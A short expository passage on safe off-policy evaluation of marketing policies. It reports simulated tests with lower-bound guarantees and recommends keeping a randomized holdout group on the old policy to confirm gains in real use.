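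Thomas reports another simulated marketing test, with 100,000 trajectories. The current policy had a click rate of 0.00432 per visit. The new policy's lower bound was 0.00447, so the new policy passed with a guaranteed gain of about 3 percent. Its true rate was 0.004957, a gain of about 15 percent. In both tests, the simulator supplied the true performance. The two studies by Chandak and colleagues also relied on simulators, so none of these results shows how often approved policies succeed with real customers or patients.

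A firm with real logs can check the verdict only by measuring the new policy in use. It should keep a small, randomly chosen share of visitors on the old policy, because the old baseline may no longer be accurate. In the running example, suppose 900 new visitors get the new policy and 100 get the old one. The 95 percent lower bound on the gain is then typically 0.066, and calculating it requires no importance weights. If the gain disappears, the firm can return to the old policy.
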